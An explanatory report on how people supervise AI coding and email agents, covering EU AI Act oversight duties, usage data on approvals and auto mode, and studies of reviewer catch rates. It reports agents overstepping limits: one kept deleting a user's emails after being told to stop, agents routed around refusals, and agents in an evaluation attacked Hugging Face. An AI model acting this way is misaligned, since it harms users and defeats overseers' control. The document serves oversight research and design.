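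Agents can act too fast for a person to intervene. Feng and colleagues ask how an off-switch should work, which matters because an agent may not stop when told to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, whereas a permission setting that blocked deletion would have protected her messages even if the agent ignored the instruction.

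Other differences make agents easier to supervise than cars. An agent can usually wait an hour for an answer, whereas a car at 110 km/h can't pause while its driver thinks. Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. But a busy agent may take a thousand actions in a day, and at that rate about eight of them would be irreversible.

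Stopping an agent isn't always safe, however. If the developer halts the billing script halfway, some customers will have corrected totals and others won't, and running it again might correct some totals twice. Engineers can often group database changes so that either all take effect or none do, but they can't do this for a batch of emails when half have gone out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

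The European Union's AI Act divides the work of human oversight of "high-risk" systems between the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

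As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

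A stop button that left the customer database half corrected would probably not meet the last requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who can see a fault but isn't allowed to stop the system therefore doesn't qualify. The organisation must also monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

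Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every action, so a deployer could choose any of the four ways of watching if it gave the overseers these abilities. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. This is a serious gap, because an overseer who answers hundreds of prompts a day may understand automation bias and still approve by habit. The duty to provide "necessary support" could be read as requiring a manageable workload, but the article does not explicitly require one.

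None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The listed fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review).

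Even then, many agents will remain outside these rules. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, classification depends on a system's intended purpose. An agent sold for ranking job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one sold for writing ordinary software or sorting a personal inbox would not, even if both used the same AI model. For regulated products, the test is partly whether the AI has a safety function. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation.

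A company can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve the agent's choices. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

### How users supervise agents

The largest body of usage evidence comes from Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with other agents built on its models. The data cover late 2025 to early 2026, when by default Claude Code asked users to approve each action, though they could switch to automatic approval.

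New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise even if people were watching less. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, but without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object. The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often.

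Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The study did not follow the same people from their first session to their 750th, so part of the difference may arise because people who trust the agent keep using it.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they can't reveal an error it hasn't recognised.

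Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes may be harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers reviewed the work later.

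These figures are already dated. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

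An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is better evidence of how closely they were reviewing. They may have engaged more with plans because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because plans more often needed changing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

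### How often people catch mistakes

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

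The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. A check must also let safe commands through, since one that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones and be useless. Even so, these limitations do not easily explain such a large gap, and routine prompts appear to have provided little protection in this test.

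People do better when they review finished work, but still miss most hidden errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

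Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

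Successful participants also spent less of their time typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer that judged oversight by keystrokes or clicks could therefore mistake the best reviewers for the least attentive. Driver monitoring systems have a similar weakness.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

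Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

People outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant in Yan's experiment. It attempted 18 actions during a day of email and travel, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 113 participants used one of three systems:

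| System | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person writes rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so they went ahead only when the person approved them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter. The rules did worst mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

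Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but a traveller might well want. The simulation also involved no real money or messages, and at about 11 minutes it was too short to show much fatigue.

### Should constant approval go?

The alternative is to limit what the agent can access, let software check its routine actions, and have people review the consequential ones. In the billing task, the agent could work on a copy of the code with no password for the live database. Software would monitor its commands. The developer would then review the new formula and approve the database update after seeing which records it would change.

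Limits on an agent's access are the strongest part of this arrangement because they don't depend on anyone staying alert. The evidence on fatigue also supports asking for human approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which is based on modelling rather than a study of people, finds that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make an agent less safe.

An invented example using Anthropic's catch rates shows how a person can stop more dangerous actions by reviewing fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, including five dangerous ones spread evenly. A person who reviews all 500, catching 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 and 5% after that, will stop about 0.3 on average. If software instead selects 50 actions for review, including four of the dangerous ones, a person who catches 17% will stop about 0.7 on average. More than four would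 still get through, so access limits and automated blocking are needed as well as fewer prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and the systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode, so the check in auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

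One argument against dropping constant approval is that automated checks can also make mistakes. The one in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In separate tests with deliberately hostile examples, improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. If a whole company relies on one check, the same flaw affects every agent at once, whereas human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

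Permission checks also don't show whether the work is right. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of its task. It may also look for another route when somebody refuses a request. Access limits may not hold, either. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an AI research institute, found in August 2026 that roughly 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

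Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though that does not show that the changes are better. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

There is a strong case against making people approve every routine command, because they catch little and tire quickly. The case against having them review the finished work is much weaker, because people reviewing code found more than a third of the hidden defects, and skilled programmers found more than half. A company that drops approval prompts should therefore give its reviewers some of the saved time to check the finished work.

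It also needs to know whether those reviews work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer misses. It also recommends moving people between tasks to limit fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. In the billing example, that would rule out a developer whose bonus depends on releasing the change by Friday.
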